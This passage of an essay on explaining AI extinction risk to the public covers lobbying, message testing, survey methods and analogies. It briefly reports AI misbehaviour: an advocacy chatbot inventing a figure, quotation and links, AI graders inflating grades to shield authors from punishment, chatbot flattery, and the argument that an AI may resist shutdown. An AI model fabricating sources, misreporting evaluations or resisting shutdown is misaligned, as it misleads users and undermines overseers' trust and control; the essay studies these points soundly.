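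But she had no comparison group, so she can't say how many would have signed without the briefing. Those who agreed to a meeting may have been more open to the argument than those who ignored her emails. Her figures also don't show which part of the briefing worked, or whether those who signed could explain the argument a week later.

lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. ControlAI gained about 94 parliamentarians a year, compared with 87 for a 2011 campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union and 45 for a climate campaign called Zero Hour. That suggests the campaign was unusually fast for a group with about three people briefing British politicians. But these campaigns took place in different years and asked for different things, so they can't stand in for parliamentarians who never got a briefing. The writers acknowledge that some of the supporters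 might have reached similar views without one. They also disclose that they belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some of its staff founded.

A fairer test would choose at random whom to approach. Suppose ControlAI listed 200 parliamentarians, invited a random 100 of them and did not contact the others for a year. If 30 of those invited signed, and 5 of the others did too, the invitations would account for about 25 signatures. ControlAI would have to count everyone it invited, including those who refused to meet, because people who accept a meeting may be more likely to sign anyway. Even then, some of those not invited would hear the argument from colleagues, so the briefings would look less effective than they were.

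Researchers have run experiments like this in American state legislatures, with conflicting results. *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) reports four experiments in which three lobbyists offered their expertise on particular bills to randomly chosen legislators. It reports no evidence that this changed the legislators' public positions. However, Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, found that giving randomly chosen legislators research on pending bills raised the number of co-sponsorships by 60 percent. When the research was critical of a bill, support for it fell. None of these bills was about human extinction, but the experiments show that expert information does not always influence politicians, so ControlAI's results need a comparison.

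Signatures don't guarantee that a government will adopt a policy, either. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence in the UK. The government replied that the bill wasn't the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

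### Three ways to shorten an argument badly

Speakers with less than 45 minutes have to cut material. They can still lose the listener even if they use short, common words. *The Best Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* describes three ways this happens ("Yud" is short for Yudkowsky). Its author admits relying mainly on instinct and conversations with newcomers, and hasn't tested the advice rigorously.

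One mistake is to shorten the sentences without adapting the ideas. For example, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* describes AI systems as "created via repeatedly modifying random systems in the direction of desired behaviors". People who already know how training works will recognise this description, but others may understand every word and still not understand the sentence. One rewrite is that "the computer learns to produce certain desired outputs", but people don't tell it how to produce them.

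That is much better, although Denise might prefer "answers" to "outputs". The rewrite also makes the argument easier to challenge. It opens by claiming that people have mostly developed technology by understanding it, and a listener who can follow that claim might point out that bakers used yeast for thousands of years without knowing what it was. AI Impacts lists a similar objection. According to the essay, the original argument did worse than average in a test on readers, but nobody seems to have tested the rewrite.

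Another mistake is to keep the wrong details. A friend of the author made a poster to explain artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do many kinds of task. On the poster, an ordinary AI learned chess by playing it, while an AGI built a chess AI and used that. The author's partner concluded that an AGI is "an AI which makes a chess AI". The three-minute talk could fail in the same way if Denise left thinking that AI is bad at finding coins. The speaker may need to explain that the game is only an example of how two different goals can look the same for a while.

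The remaining mistake is to compress an argument until it no longer sounds like something a person would say. Another summary of the arguments included the line "An orangutan uses a stick to control juice, while humans … control the orangutan". The author instead uses chimpanzees, which are stronger than humans but end up in our zoos because we are more intelligent. The author then asks whether chimps are better off because a more intelligent species exists.

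To catch these mistakes, the author imagines asking the listener to repeat the argument and considers which answer would show that the listener had understood it. Asking a real listener would be even better.

### Talks, questions and chatbots

A talk gives everybody the same explanation, whatever they already believe. Suppose Denise accepts everything except that a program could act on the world. In the ten-minute talk, that point takes up 250 words, or less than two minutes, and the rest covers things she already accepts. In a ten-minute conversation, the speaker could spend the whole time on the point she doubts. But having such conversations with 100 people, one at a time, would take almost 17 hours.

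Question time is a compromise. At Harvard, objections and questions filled about four-fifths of the event, but the surveys can't show whether the talk or the answers changed people's minds. Questions also come only from people willing to speak in public, so if Denise is embarrassed to ask what a data centre is, she may have to listen to a programmer argue about a model's weights. And if someone asks about copies of an AI before the audience knows that an AI is a file, the speaker has to give a confusing answer or ask everyone to wait.

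A talk has the advantage that the speaker can check its facts and put the steps of the argument in order beforehand. Researchers can also test a fixed talk more easily, because everyone hears the same words.

Chatbots could combine some of the advantages, since they can answer thousands of people individually at little cost. Advocates have built one that asks people why they doubt that AI will kill everyone, then tries to answer their objections. Its makers gave it detailed instructions explaining why they think the problem is hard, and judged about a third of its answers basically perfect. They also asked users to rate how much it had changed their minds, but people who leave ratings may not be typical, and at least one person gave it zero because they already agreed.

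When one user asked for figures, the chatbot invented a percentage and a quotation from a real paper, and gave broken links. The makers replied that users rarely asked it for such figures, and that it had said elsewhere in the conversation that most researchers don't expect AI to kill everyone. But newcomers are the least able to spot an invented figure, and one who finds out later may distrust the sound arguments as well.

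A chatbot that argues well for a true conclusion could probably argue well for a false one if somebody changed its instructions. The makers shared this worry and kept the instructions private. So if a chatbot persuades someone, that is weak evidence that its argument was right. It would be more informative to let people put their objections to one chatbot that defends the argument and another that attacks it.

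### How much accuracy to give up

Any short explanation leaves out things that are true. Some people who explain AI risk to the public think getting the broad idea across matters far more than perfect accuracy. Someone who believes the Earth is flat only needs to hear that it's round, and will probably stop following if she's told that it's an oblate spheroid, bulging slightly at the equator.

García Martínez puts more weight on honesty. She gives every party the same message, because parliamentarians talk to each other and would stop trusting her if it changed. She advises advocates to say how certain they are and to admit when a question is outside their expertise. She thinks confidence alone impresses nobody in Parliament, because so many people there sound confident. The Center for AI Safety likewise tells speakers to avoid exaggeration and not to pretend to have all the answers.

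These views conflict less than they seem to, because leaving out a detail is different from saying something false. Calling the Earth "round" works because the bulge doesn't affect whether the Earth is flat. A speaker explaining AI can test an omission by asking whether the listener would think differently about the conclusion if she knew the missing detail.

The three-minute version leaves out the second stage of training, on example conversations and people's ratings, so it gives the impression that guessing the next word was enough to produce a system that holds a conversation. Denise could learn about the second stage without changing her mind about whether anyone can read a goal in the numbers. But she might reasonably wonder whether the ratings give the AI a safe goal, and the customer ratings example only partly answers that. A speaker with another minute should mention the second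 stage.

A worse problem with the 30-second version is its claim that an AI with an unwanted goal "will have a reason to stop us interfering", which applies mainly to an AI with long-term goals. An AI that only wanted to finish a bus timetable by five o'clock might have very little reason to resist. Changing "will" to "may well" adds only one word and makes the sentence more accurate.

Slogans such as "nobody understands AI" are easy to refute. Engineers know how they train a model, and researchers understand some of what happens inside it. A listener who learns this from a friend in software may decide that the whole argument rests on a mistake. "Nobody can reliably check what it's trying to do" is only a little longer and much harder to refute.

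Admitting uncertainty doesn't take long either. "I can't say how likely this is, and people who've studied it disagree" takes about five seconds. That's less than one percent of a ten-minute talk but about a sixth of a 30-second answer, where the speaker would have to drop a step of the argument to make room. Words such as "could" and "may" convey some of the same uncertainty and take almost no time, but listeners may not notice them. If Denise has half a minute and asks whether AI is going to kill everyone, a speaker who doesn't know should probably spend five seconds saying so.

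## How experiments measure understanding and persuasion

Researchers use surveys and experiments to try to find out which version of a talk explains an argument better or persuades more people, but their results depend heavily on how they ask. In one study, about four people in five said three minutes of reading had made them more concerned about AI. In another, about two-thirds gave exactly the same estimate of the danger before and after reading a short argument.

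### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts. The texts were a summary of experts' warnings, an explanation of instrumental convergence, a story about people gradually losing control of AI, and an analogy. In the analogy, an eight-year-old with a trillion-dollar company has to hire an adult to run it and can't tell the honest applicants from the schemers. Participants spent about three minutes on the material, then answered two multiple-choice questions about how it had affected their views. Seventy-nine said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80 said they were more supportive of regulation.

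Wilson concluded that changing people's minds about AI risk is "highly tractable". But he didn't ask participants beforehand how concerned they were, and no comparison group read an unrelated text. His result therefore relies on participants knowing how their own opinions changed, and people are often wrong about that.

Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, checked such answers against experiments. In one example, people read about a Republican legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him, 87 percent of Democrats said less likely, while most Republicans said it made no difference. Graham and Coppock also showed some people the profile with the accusation and others the same profile without it, then asked both groups how likely they were to support him. Among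 Democrats, the accusation made almost no difference. Among Republicans, it lowered support by two points on a seven-point scale. Across ten pieces of information, each tested on both parties, people's own accounts pointed in the wrong direction in 12 of 20 cases.

This is probably because people use the question to say what they think now. If Denise was already worried about AI and Wilson asked how the text had affected her concern, she might choose "more concerned" simply because she is concerned.

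Party loyalty may have made this problem worse in Graham and Coppock's examples, and AI divides the parties less. But the online survey company SurveyMonkey found something similar with a question much closer to Wilson's. When it asked people directly how a new variant had changed their concern about COVID, 39 percent said they were more concerned. It asked another group to report their concern and then imagine what it would have been without the variant, and by that measure only 17 percent were more concerned. People can also miss real changes. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment in which many of the students whose answers had changed said their opinions hadn't.

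Wilson also reported a medium effect size of 0.228 as evidence that reading had shifted people's concern. That statistic, Cohen's *f*, measures how much the results differed among the four texts. If all four had raised concern by the same large amount, it would have been zero. The differences could also be due to chance. If all four texts worked equally well, differences at least that large would appear about 18 percent of the time.

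### Asking the same question twice

In a pre/post design, researchers ask people the same question before and after a message and work out the change themselves. Kestin and Soares did this at Harvard. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a series of polls that used the same method on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest poll. Each person went through these steps:

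1. They estimated the probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or take away much of its power.
2. They read one of eleven short texts.
3. They said whether they understood it, what they thought of it and how compelling it was, from 1 to 5.
4. They estimated the probability again.

Ten of the eleven texts were arguments. One was that people dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so an AI with abilities superior to ours would dominate us. The eleventh was an irrelevant text about AI and music, used as a control.

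In the largest poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. If 500 people answered, about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If each of those 175 people had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7 percent of the time.

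Some people's answers also change when their opinions don't. Some respondents gave their estimates with a slider, some typed a number, and some chose a button for a range such as 5–25 percent. Slider users' answers changed much more in both directions, probably because it's hard to select 37 percent again if you've forgotten that you chose it. Buttons can hide large changes and exaggerate small ones. Someone who went from 6 to 24 percent would press the same button both times, while a change from 24 to 26 percent would count as a move to a new range.

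The buttons also lowered people's first estimates, before they had read anything. Nathan Young, who worked on the polls, suggested that buttons for "under 1 percent" and "1–5 percent" made low answers seem more acceptable. Researchers then have to decide what number a button stands for. AI Impacts used roughly the geometric mean of each range, which for 5–25 percent is

$$\sqrt{5 \times 25} \approx 11$$

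Kestin and Soares used midpoints, which would count the same answer as 15 percent. Both choices are defensible, but they differ by almost 4 points on a single answer, and the average change in the poll was 1.3 points.

Some answers were very strange. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling, then lowered their estimate from 26 percent to zero. AI Impacts calls the polls "small and scrappy" and didn't check its analysis carefully, but it was unusually open about results that made little sense.

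### What a control group adds

Even a clear rise wouldn't prove that the argument caused it. Denise might give a higher number the second time just because she has spent five minutes thinking about extinction. To isolate the argument's effect, researchers decide at random who reads it and who reads something irrelevant. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else. If the argument's readers moved up by 1.3 points and the control group by 0.9, the argument would account for only 0.4 points of the rise.

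AI Impacts' control text argued that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third worst of the eleven texts at raising people's estimates, so two of the real arguments did worse. But people rated it the third most compelling. All eleven texts had average ratings between 2 and 3 out of 5.

This may mean that the public can't tell an argument from a non sequitur. But someone who gave the text a 4 may have meant that AI will change music, which is a reasonable belief. AI Impacts also introduced the text, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, so some people may have looked for a threat and found one, such as musicians losing their jobs. We therefore can't tell from the ratings how well people judge arguments about extinction, but they do show that how compelling people find a text is a poor measure of whether it has persuaded them that AI is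 dangerous.

A test can also be too crude to detect a real change. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports an experiment on whether articles that describe AI in human terms shift readers' views. The researchers gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI. If even those articles had no measurable effect, finding no effect from the subtler wording would be weak evidence that it has none.

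### Showing people the objections

In its first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If the 28 who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 80. When AI Impacts left the counterarguments out of two later polls, estimates rose overall.

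The counterarguments are the most likely explanation, although different people took each poll and nobody assigned them to the two versions at random. It could be reasonable for people to worry less after reading an argument for danger and some objections than after reading no argument, though this seems odd and one commenter called the result embarrassing for humanity. Suppose Denise starts with an estimate of 20 percent because she assumes that the experts have a very good reason to worry. She then reads that AI will dominate us because it's cleverer, followed by the objection, listed on AI Impacts' website, that elephants are much cleverer than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them. If the argument about cleverness is the best reason anyone has to worry, she is right to lower her estimate.

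The website lists objections without answering them, and the commenter suggested adding a reply to each. Estimates rose at Harvard, where Soares replied to objections, but a fair test would randomly assign people to hear the argument alone, the argument with objections, or the argument with objections and replies. Nobody has run such a test. A speaker who leaves out the objections may win more agreement, but she could lose some of it when her listeners hear them from somebody else.

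### How many people a reliable test needs

With 500 people and eleven texts, about 45 people read each one. To see whether that is enough, suppose that a real argument raises estimates by 1.3 points more than the control does. Suppose also that the changes in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard deviation measures how widely the changes are spread, and 10 is an assumption, since AI Impacts doesn't report it. The number of people needed in each group is about

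$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 10^2}{1.3^2} \approx 930$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between equally effective texts to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A test of all eleven texts would need more than 10,000 people. With 45 people per text, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, so a repeat of AI Impacts' study could easily rank the ten arguments in a different order.

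If the standard deviation were 20 points, each group would need four times as many people, or about 3,700.

Asking people for their opinions beforehand as well as afterwards saves money, because opinions differ much more between people than they change. If researchers asked only afterwards, they would need about 5,800 people in each group to detect a 1.3-point difference, assuming estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points. Jordan and colleagues cite an earlier calculation that detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation would take about 1,000 people in total if researchers asked only afterwards, but 200 to 600 if they asked before as well.

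Survey researchers used to worry that asking a question twice would distort the second answer, perhaps because people want to seem consistent. Jordan and colleagues tested this on 13,163 Americans by repeating six political experiments with and without the first question. They found that asking twice made the effects look slightly smaller, but they still recommend it for most purposes because the gain in precision usually outweighs the distortion.

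### Choosing the best and worst message

Ratings from 1 to 5 don't separate messages well when every message scores between 2 and 3. Some people also give everything a 4, while others never go above 2. Maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) avoids both problems by showing people a few messages at a time and asking them to pick the most and least compelling.

Suppose ten people see the same four messages about AI risk:

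| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin game | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) / 10 = +0.4 |
| The chess grandmaster | 3 | 2 | (3 − 2) / 10 = +0.1 |
| Stuxnet | 2 | 3 | (2 − 3) / 10 = −0.1 |
| Fuel for any journey | 0 | 4 | (0 − 4) / 10 = −0.4 |

A score of zero means that people picked a message as best and worst equally often. Researchers often analyze the same kind of choices with a more complex statistical model.

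*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used MaxDiff to compare 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions, and each question showed four randomly chosen messages. Each person saw a given message three or four times, and the whole group saw it about 3,500 times. This is a lot of data for the money, and the ranking is probably much more stable than one based on 45 people per text.

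A MaxDiff score only shows how a message compares with the others tested. The scores in the table always add up to zero because every "most" comes with a "least", so the table could look the same whether all four messages convinced everybody or nobody. A message can also rise in the ranking without improving if researchers replace the other messages with worse ones.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Their MaxDiff test didn't record whether anyone acted, and it had no comparison group that saw no messages. Existential risk ranked last among the six themes, and they concluded that it isn't effective for engaging the public. The ranking can't establish that, since the least compelling of six themes might still persuade some people. MaxDiff would be more useful for narrowing 18 messages down to two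 or three, which researchers could then test against a control.

### Testing whether people understood

None of these measures shows whether people could follow the argument. Of the persuasion studies described so far, AI Impacts came closest, but it only asked people whether they understood.

| Study | Same question before and after? | Irrelevant text for comparison? | Test of understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
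| Wilson | No | No | No |
| AI Impacts | Yes | Yes | No, but people said whether they understood |
| Kestin and Soares | Yes | No | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | No | No |

Asking people whether they understand an argument is a weak test because people overrate their understanding. The Rutgers survey of what Americans know about AI tested their knowledge with a quiz, but someone could answer every question correctly without having heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

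A quiz on the argument could include the question "According to the text, why might an AI try to stop people switching it off?" The options might be that it would be afraid, that it couldn't reach its goal once it was off, that a programmer told it to, or that it hated people. The words "according to the text" let a reader answer correctly even if they think the argument is nonsense. Without those words, the quiz would partly measure agreement.

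On a multiple-choice question with four options, people who guess will be right a quarter of the time, and some people will already know the answer. Researchers can account for both by asking the same question of a control group that hasn't read the text. If 70 percent of readers and 40 percent of the control group answered correctly, the text would have raised the share of correct answers by about 30 percentage points.

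Recognising the right answer is easier than explaining it, so a stricter test would ask people to restate the argument in their own words. Two markers could then check which steps each person had included, without knowing which text that person had read. This takes longer, but it would identify people who remember an example and miss its point. Researchers could also ask about a new case, for example why an AI that books hotel rooms might try to get more money or computers, which people who had only memorised the example about fuel would struggle to explain.

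*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) had people write a description of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, based on a picture, both before and after reading. Few persuasion studies collect writing at both points. The descriptions show how people talk about AI rather than whether they can follow an argument, but the same design would work for asking them to restate one.

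The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies public awareness of these risks, has used another kind of open question since December 2022. It asks people to list the three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The question doesn't mention AI, so it can't prompt that answer. People count as aware if they name AI, robots or computers, but not if they only write "technology". However, someone could name AI because they had just watched *The Terminator*, without knowing any of the argument for the risk.

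### Helpful participants

People may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, which is called a demand effect. Wilson's first 20 participants were his friends and family, who by his account had listened to him talk about AI risk for months, so they almost certainly knew which answer he hoped for.

People who take surveys online seem less inclined than laboratory participants to give researchers the answers they expect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. On average, this didn't change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answer didn't consistently change them. Most of the risk in laboratory studies comes from hints researchers give in person, which can't happen in an online survey.

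Small effects are still vulnerable to experimenter demand. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) tried to create demand effects in 11 standard tasks. They estimated limits on the distortion that averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they consider modest. With a standard deviation of 10 points, however, that is 1.3 points, as large as the average rise in the AI Impacts poll. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026, a different Wilson) conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. AI Impacts may have reduced it by presenting the control group's text about music as an argument for danger, which gave that group the same reason as everyone else to give a higher number the second time.

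### Who answers, and for how long it lasts

Most of these studies recruited people who take online surveys for money. Wilson found 80 of his participants through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and required only that they live in the United States. Random assignment makes a comparison fair among the participants, but the same text might affect other people differently.

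Researchers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to people whom the sample lacks. Suppose 70 percent of a sample went to university, compared with 40 percent of the country, and that a text raises graduates' estimates by 1 point and everyone else's by 4. The average rise in the sample is 1.9 points, but in the country it would be 2.8:

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 4 = 2.8$$

Trippenbach and colleagues weighted their results by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. People who fill in surveys every day may read more carefully than someone who has just finished a shift at work, or they may click through quickly to earn more.

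All four studies in the table measured opinions straight away. Denise might raise her estimate after reading about the coin game and return to her original one by the weekend, or she might talk it over with her nephew and grow more worried. To learn whether the effect lasts, researchers would have to question both groups again after a few weeks. If 40 percent of people didn't come back, they would have to start with about 1,550 in each group to end up with 930. If half of a 1.3-point effect had faded by then, they would need about 3,700 in each group at the end, which means starting with about 6,200. Dropouts could also bias the results. Readers who found the argument silly may be the least willing to answer more questions about it, and without them the text's effect would seem to last better than it did.

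## Which definitions and comparisons help

A comparison saves time because the listener already understands one side of it. Suppose a speaker wants Denise to understand why destroying one computer might not get rid of an AI. The speaker tells her that a trained AI is like a recipe. She knows that burning a recipe card doesn't get rid of the dish if other people have copies, so she can see the point without learning about data centres. But she also knows other things about recipes, and the speaker hasn't told her which of them apply to AI.

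| What Denise knows about recipes | Does it hold for a trained AI? |
|---|---|
| Destroying one copy leaves the others | Yes |
| A copy is useless without a kitchen | Yes, since a large model needs specialised chips |
| A recipe does nothing by itself | Only while the file is in storage |
| Somebody wrote every line | No |

The last row could undo much of the speaker's work, because a comparison that explains copying has brought back the belief that a programmer typed in everything the AI does. Adding "except that nobody wrote it" would help, but speakers who know how training works may never notice the problem.

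One clear example can prove that something is possible. *Analogy bank for AI safety* suggests mentioning cigarettes to someone who doubts that any technology could do more harm than good. The example shows that such technologies exist, but not that AI is one of them. A speaker can also pick whichever comparison suits the conclusion. A listener will expect trouble if AI is compared to a tame wolf and help if it's compared to a sheepdog, but neither comparison is evidence about AI.

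### Chess, animals and evolution

Chess ratings can put a number on how sure Denise should be that a grandmaster would beat her, even if she can't predict the moves. If one player's rating is *d* points lower than the other's, the usual formula predicts that the weaker player will score this many points per game, with a draw worth half a point:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

A beginner like Denise might have a rating of 800 and a grandmaster 2,500, so she should expect to score about one point in every 18,000 games. The formula is less reliable for gaps this large, but Denise would still almost certainly lose.

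Chess differs from a real conflict because it has no luck and both players can see the whole board. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by a writer with a background in social science and national security, points out that in war, far stronger sides sometimes lose through bad luck or surprises. An AI's plan would probably depend on what people did, which is hard to predict. The reviewer therefore expects a period in which an AI might be able to defeat humanity but could also fail. Comparing AI to a chess grandmaster leaves that period out, because a grandmaster has already mastered the game.

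Yudkowsky and Soares also use chess to explain goals. In their example, as described by the legal and security website Lawfare, a chess program protects its queen because doing so helps it win. This is a good way to show that training for success can produce something that looks like wanting, without feelings. But the program won't try to stop anyone from closing the laptop, because it plans only moves on the board. The argument about AI risk depends on a system that makes plans about the world, including the computer it runs on.

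Comparisons with other species explain how harm can happen without hatred. The semi-outsider review describes ranchers who shoot wolves to protect their cattle, and developers who build suburbs on the wolves' habitat without thinking about wolves. The suburb example seems especially useful for Denise if she assumes that only an evil machine would hurt people.

She might reply that there are still plenty of animals. Transformer's *Book Review* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares have no compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around. A commenter replied that side effects of human activity endanger more than half of primate species. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the book's website, points out that the number of horses fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910, and that the remaining ones survive because people like them. The important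 question is then whether an AI would like people, which the comparison with horses can't settle.

The semi-outsider reviewer has a different objection. The reviewer is much cleverer than the mosquitoes in the back yard, dislikes them and could poison them, but doesn't because the poison would also kill butterflies and fireflies. An AI with several goals might spare people for some equally indirect reason. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a single goal the AI could never fully satisfy would be enough to make it use up everything. That would be true of an AI that didn't mind what happened to its other goals, but the reviewer's point is that pursuing one goal can interfere with others.

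A bigger weakness of the comparison is that wolves didn't build humans, so they never had the chance to test an early human, find out what it wanted and retrain it. The fate of wolves can help Denise see why sharing the world with something more capable and indifferent would be bad, but it gives her little reason to think that people will fail to control what they build.

Evolution is a better comparison for that, because it is a process that shapes minds. Soares used it on the podcast Clearer Thinking when the host asked why helpful chatbots didn't reassure him. Until people invented junk food, a taste for sugar looked the same as a taste for nourishment, and an AI could likewise behave helpfully as long as that was the best way to get something else.

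The book's example of this is sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, but the example confused the semi-outsider reviewer. The reviewer reasoned that evolution favours reproduction and eating too much sugar can harm fertility, so sucralose might bring people closer to what evolution favours. Nobody starves because they prefer sweetener to food, either. The reviewer knew that this wasn't the intended lesson, but said that "the trouble with analogies is that they don't tell me where to stop." Contraception would probably be a clearer example. Evolution made sex feel good because it led to children, but people now use contraception to have sex without having children.

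Even a clear example doesn't answer Kraus's objection that engineers, unlike evolution, can run tests and make changes. That makes them more like dog breeders. Most dogs are friendly, although breeders have produced some that can hardly breathe. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, adds that today's AI systems learn from human writing, so they needn't end up with alien desires. Chatbots' flattery, for example, is easy to understand because it keeps people using them. She agrees, however, that the methods that improved early chatbots may not work on much more capable systems. Evolution shows that training for one thing can produce a desire for another, but it doesn't show how often this would happen if developers were watching for it.

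### The parables in the book

One chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins with a parable about birds that care about the stones in their nests. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would have no more reason to fill the future with happy people than people have to keep a prime number of stones at home. The comparison is a memorable way to say that one creature can care enormously about something that doesn't matter at all to another. But Denise would have to remember what a prime number is, imagine a bird that cares about it, and then work out which creature stands for her.

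Reviewers disagreed about whether the book's parables help. Transformer praised its "elegant analogies" and found the parables often effective, but also "needlessly self-referential". One parable opens with the disclaimer that nothing like it ever happened, "it being just a parable". The semi-outsider reviewer found the book "genuinely pleasant to read" and came away more worried, though not convinced. That reviewer called the parables distracting and thought the book was best when it gave facts, such as the nonsense word that made some language models behave strangely.

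Transformer also admired an image near the end of the book, in which AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone. Nobody knows how many rungs there are. The image quickly explains why companies might keep climbing even if they were frightened. It also assumes that the top rung explodes and that the ladder gives no warning, both of which critics dispute.

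Other critics wanted evidence. Collier wrote that the book was "full of examples that don't quite make sense". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that it relies on vague theory, illustrated by long parables, where they expected proof. They are not neutral, since their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world, but a reader with no such stake could make the same complaint. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objected that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things. The reviewer later acknowledged that an Anthropic experiment might be early evidence of this, which was further than any parable had moved them. AI models grading transcripts gave good grades about 74 percent of the time when they had learned that a bad grade would get the author punished, but only 3 percent of the time when a good grade would lead to punishment.

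These are the opinions of a few people, most of whom already knew the debate. Collier admits she can't guess whether newcomers will find the book convincing.

### What FrameWorks tested

The FrameWorks Institute has tested comparisons on thousands of people, though its aim was to help them see how AI can repeat the unfairness in its data. In December 2022, its researchers tried seven metaphors in short video interviews with 50 people. The institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) includes a supplement on methods.

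| Metaphor | Intended lesson |
|---|---|
| Amplifier | AI turns up the volume of any bias in the data |
| Steroids | AI makes computers better at prediction, with side effects |
| Telescope | AI magnifies bias and can distort the picture |
| Film plot | AI predicts from familiar patterns, as viewers spot a villain by his looks |
| Credit score | Predictions from past behaviour can repeat past discrimination |
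| Rigged game | The designers' favouritism decides who wins |
| Router saw | A saw with a small error in its set-up cuts further and further off course |

Of these seven, FrameWorks now recommends only the amplifier, along with an echo, which it added later. Neither was meant to explain how an AI could come to have a goal. The saw is perhaps the most useful of the seven for explaining this, because it shows how a small early mistake grows, but a saw doesn't resist being adjusted.

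The researchers tested definitions of AI on 250 people. Participants first explained AI in their own words and rated how far they agreed with nine statements about it. Each person then read one of five definitions and rated the statements again. All five definitions described AI as a way to find patterns in large amounts of data, and two also said what it lacks, such as consciousness. Afterwards, 21 percent said their understanding had changed, and answers to the nine statements improved on average. The two best definitions were a plain one, which called AI a computer process for finding patterns, and one that added that AI has no awareness or consciousness.

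This was a weak test. Everybody read a definition, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice. One of the nine statements was "AI is designed to search for patterns in data", which people could agree with only because they had just read it.

The three survey experiments were much larger, with 7,867 US adults. The researchers assigned people at random to read one of 32 short messages or to go straight to the questions, which gives about 225 people per group. They turned the answers into scores from 0 to 100, where 100 means strong agreement. FrameWorks published these differences from the group that read nothing:

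| Message | Belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.42 and −6.23 |
| "Garbage in = garbage out" (two versions) | AI is unbiased | About −3 in both |
| "Garbage in = garbage out" (two versions) | Biased AI causes harm | +2.75 to +7.24 |
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −3.99 |
| AI amplifies bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57 |
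| AI echoes bias | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75 |
| AI echoes bias and the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50 |

To see how much of this could be luck, suppose the scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is an assumption. With 225 people per group, chance alone would produce differences of up to about this size 95 percent of the time:

$$1.96 \times 20 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{225}} \approx 3.7$$

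The plain echo message may therefore have had no effect, and FrameWorks classes several other results, including the +3.57, as only marginal. It compared 32 messages on at least five sets of questions, which makes at least 160 comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, about eight of those would pass the usual significance test by chance.

The larger effects are probably real, but they don't show that metaphors work. The stronger echo message added a plain statement that powerful people have a lot of control and everyone else has very little, and that statement alone may have produced the effect. To test a metaphor, researchers would have to give another group the same passage without it. The surveys also included questions about support for new laws, but FrameWorks published figures only for what people believed.

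### A definition that reassures people

The FrameWorks Institute recommends telling people that AI is a computer process for finding patterns, that it isn't conscious, and that people choose its data, design it and interpret its results. Some participants in the group sessions and interviews had said that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. FrameWorks reports that hearing that AI isn't conscious seemed to reassure them, and that they began to talk about it as a technology people can control.

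FrameWorks counts this as a success. People may see no point in asking for rules if they think of AI as an unstoppable force, but they can ask for better data once they know that somebody chose it. The group sessions discussed examples from health insurance, policing and child welfare, where a biased prediction can leave a sick person without treatment or break up a family. Someone who wants to prevent these harms has good reason to steer the conversation away from extinction.

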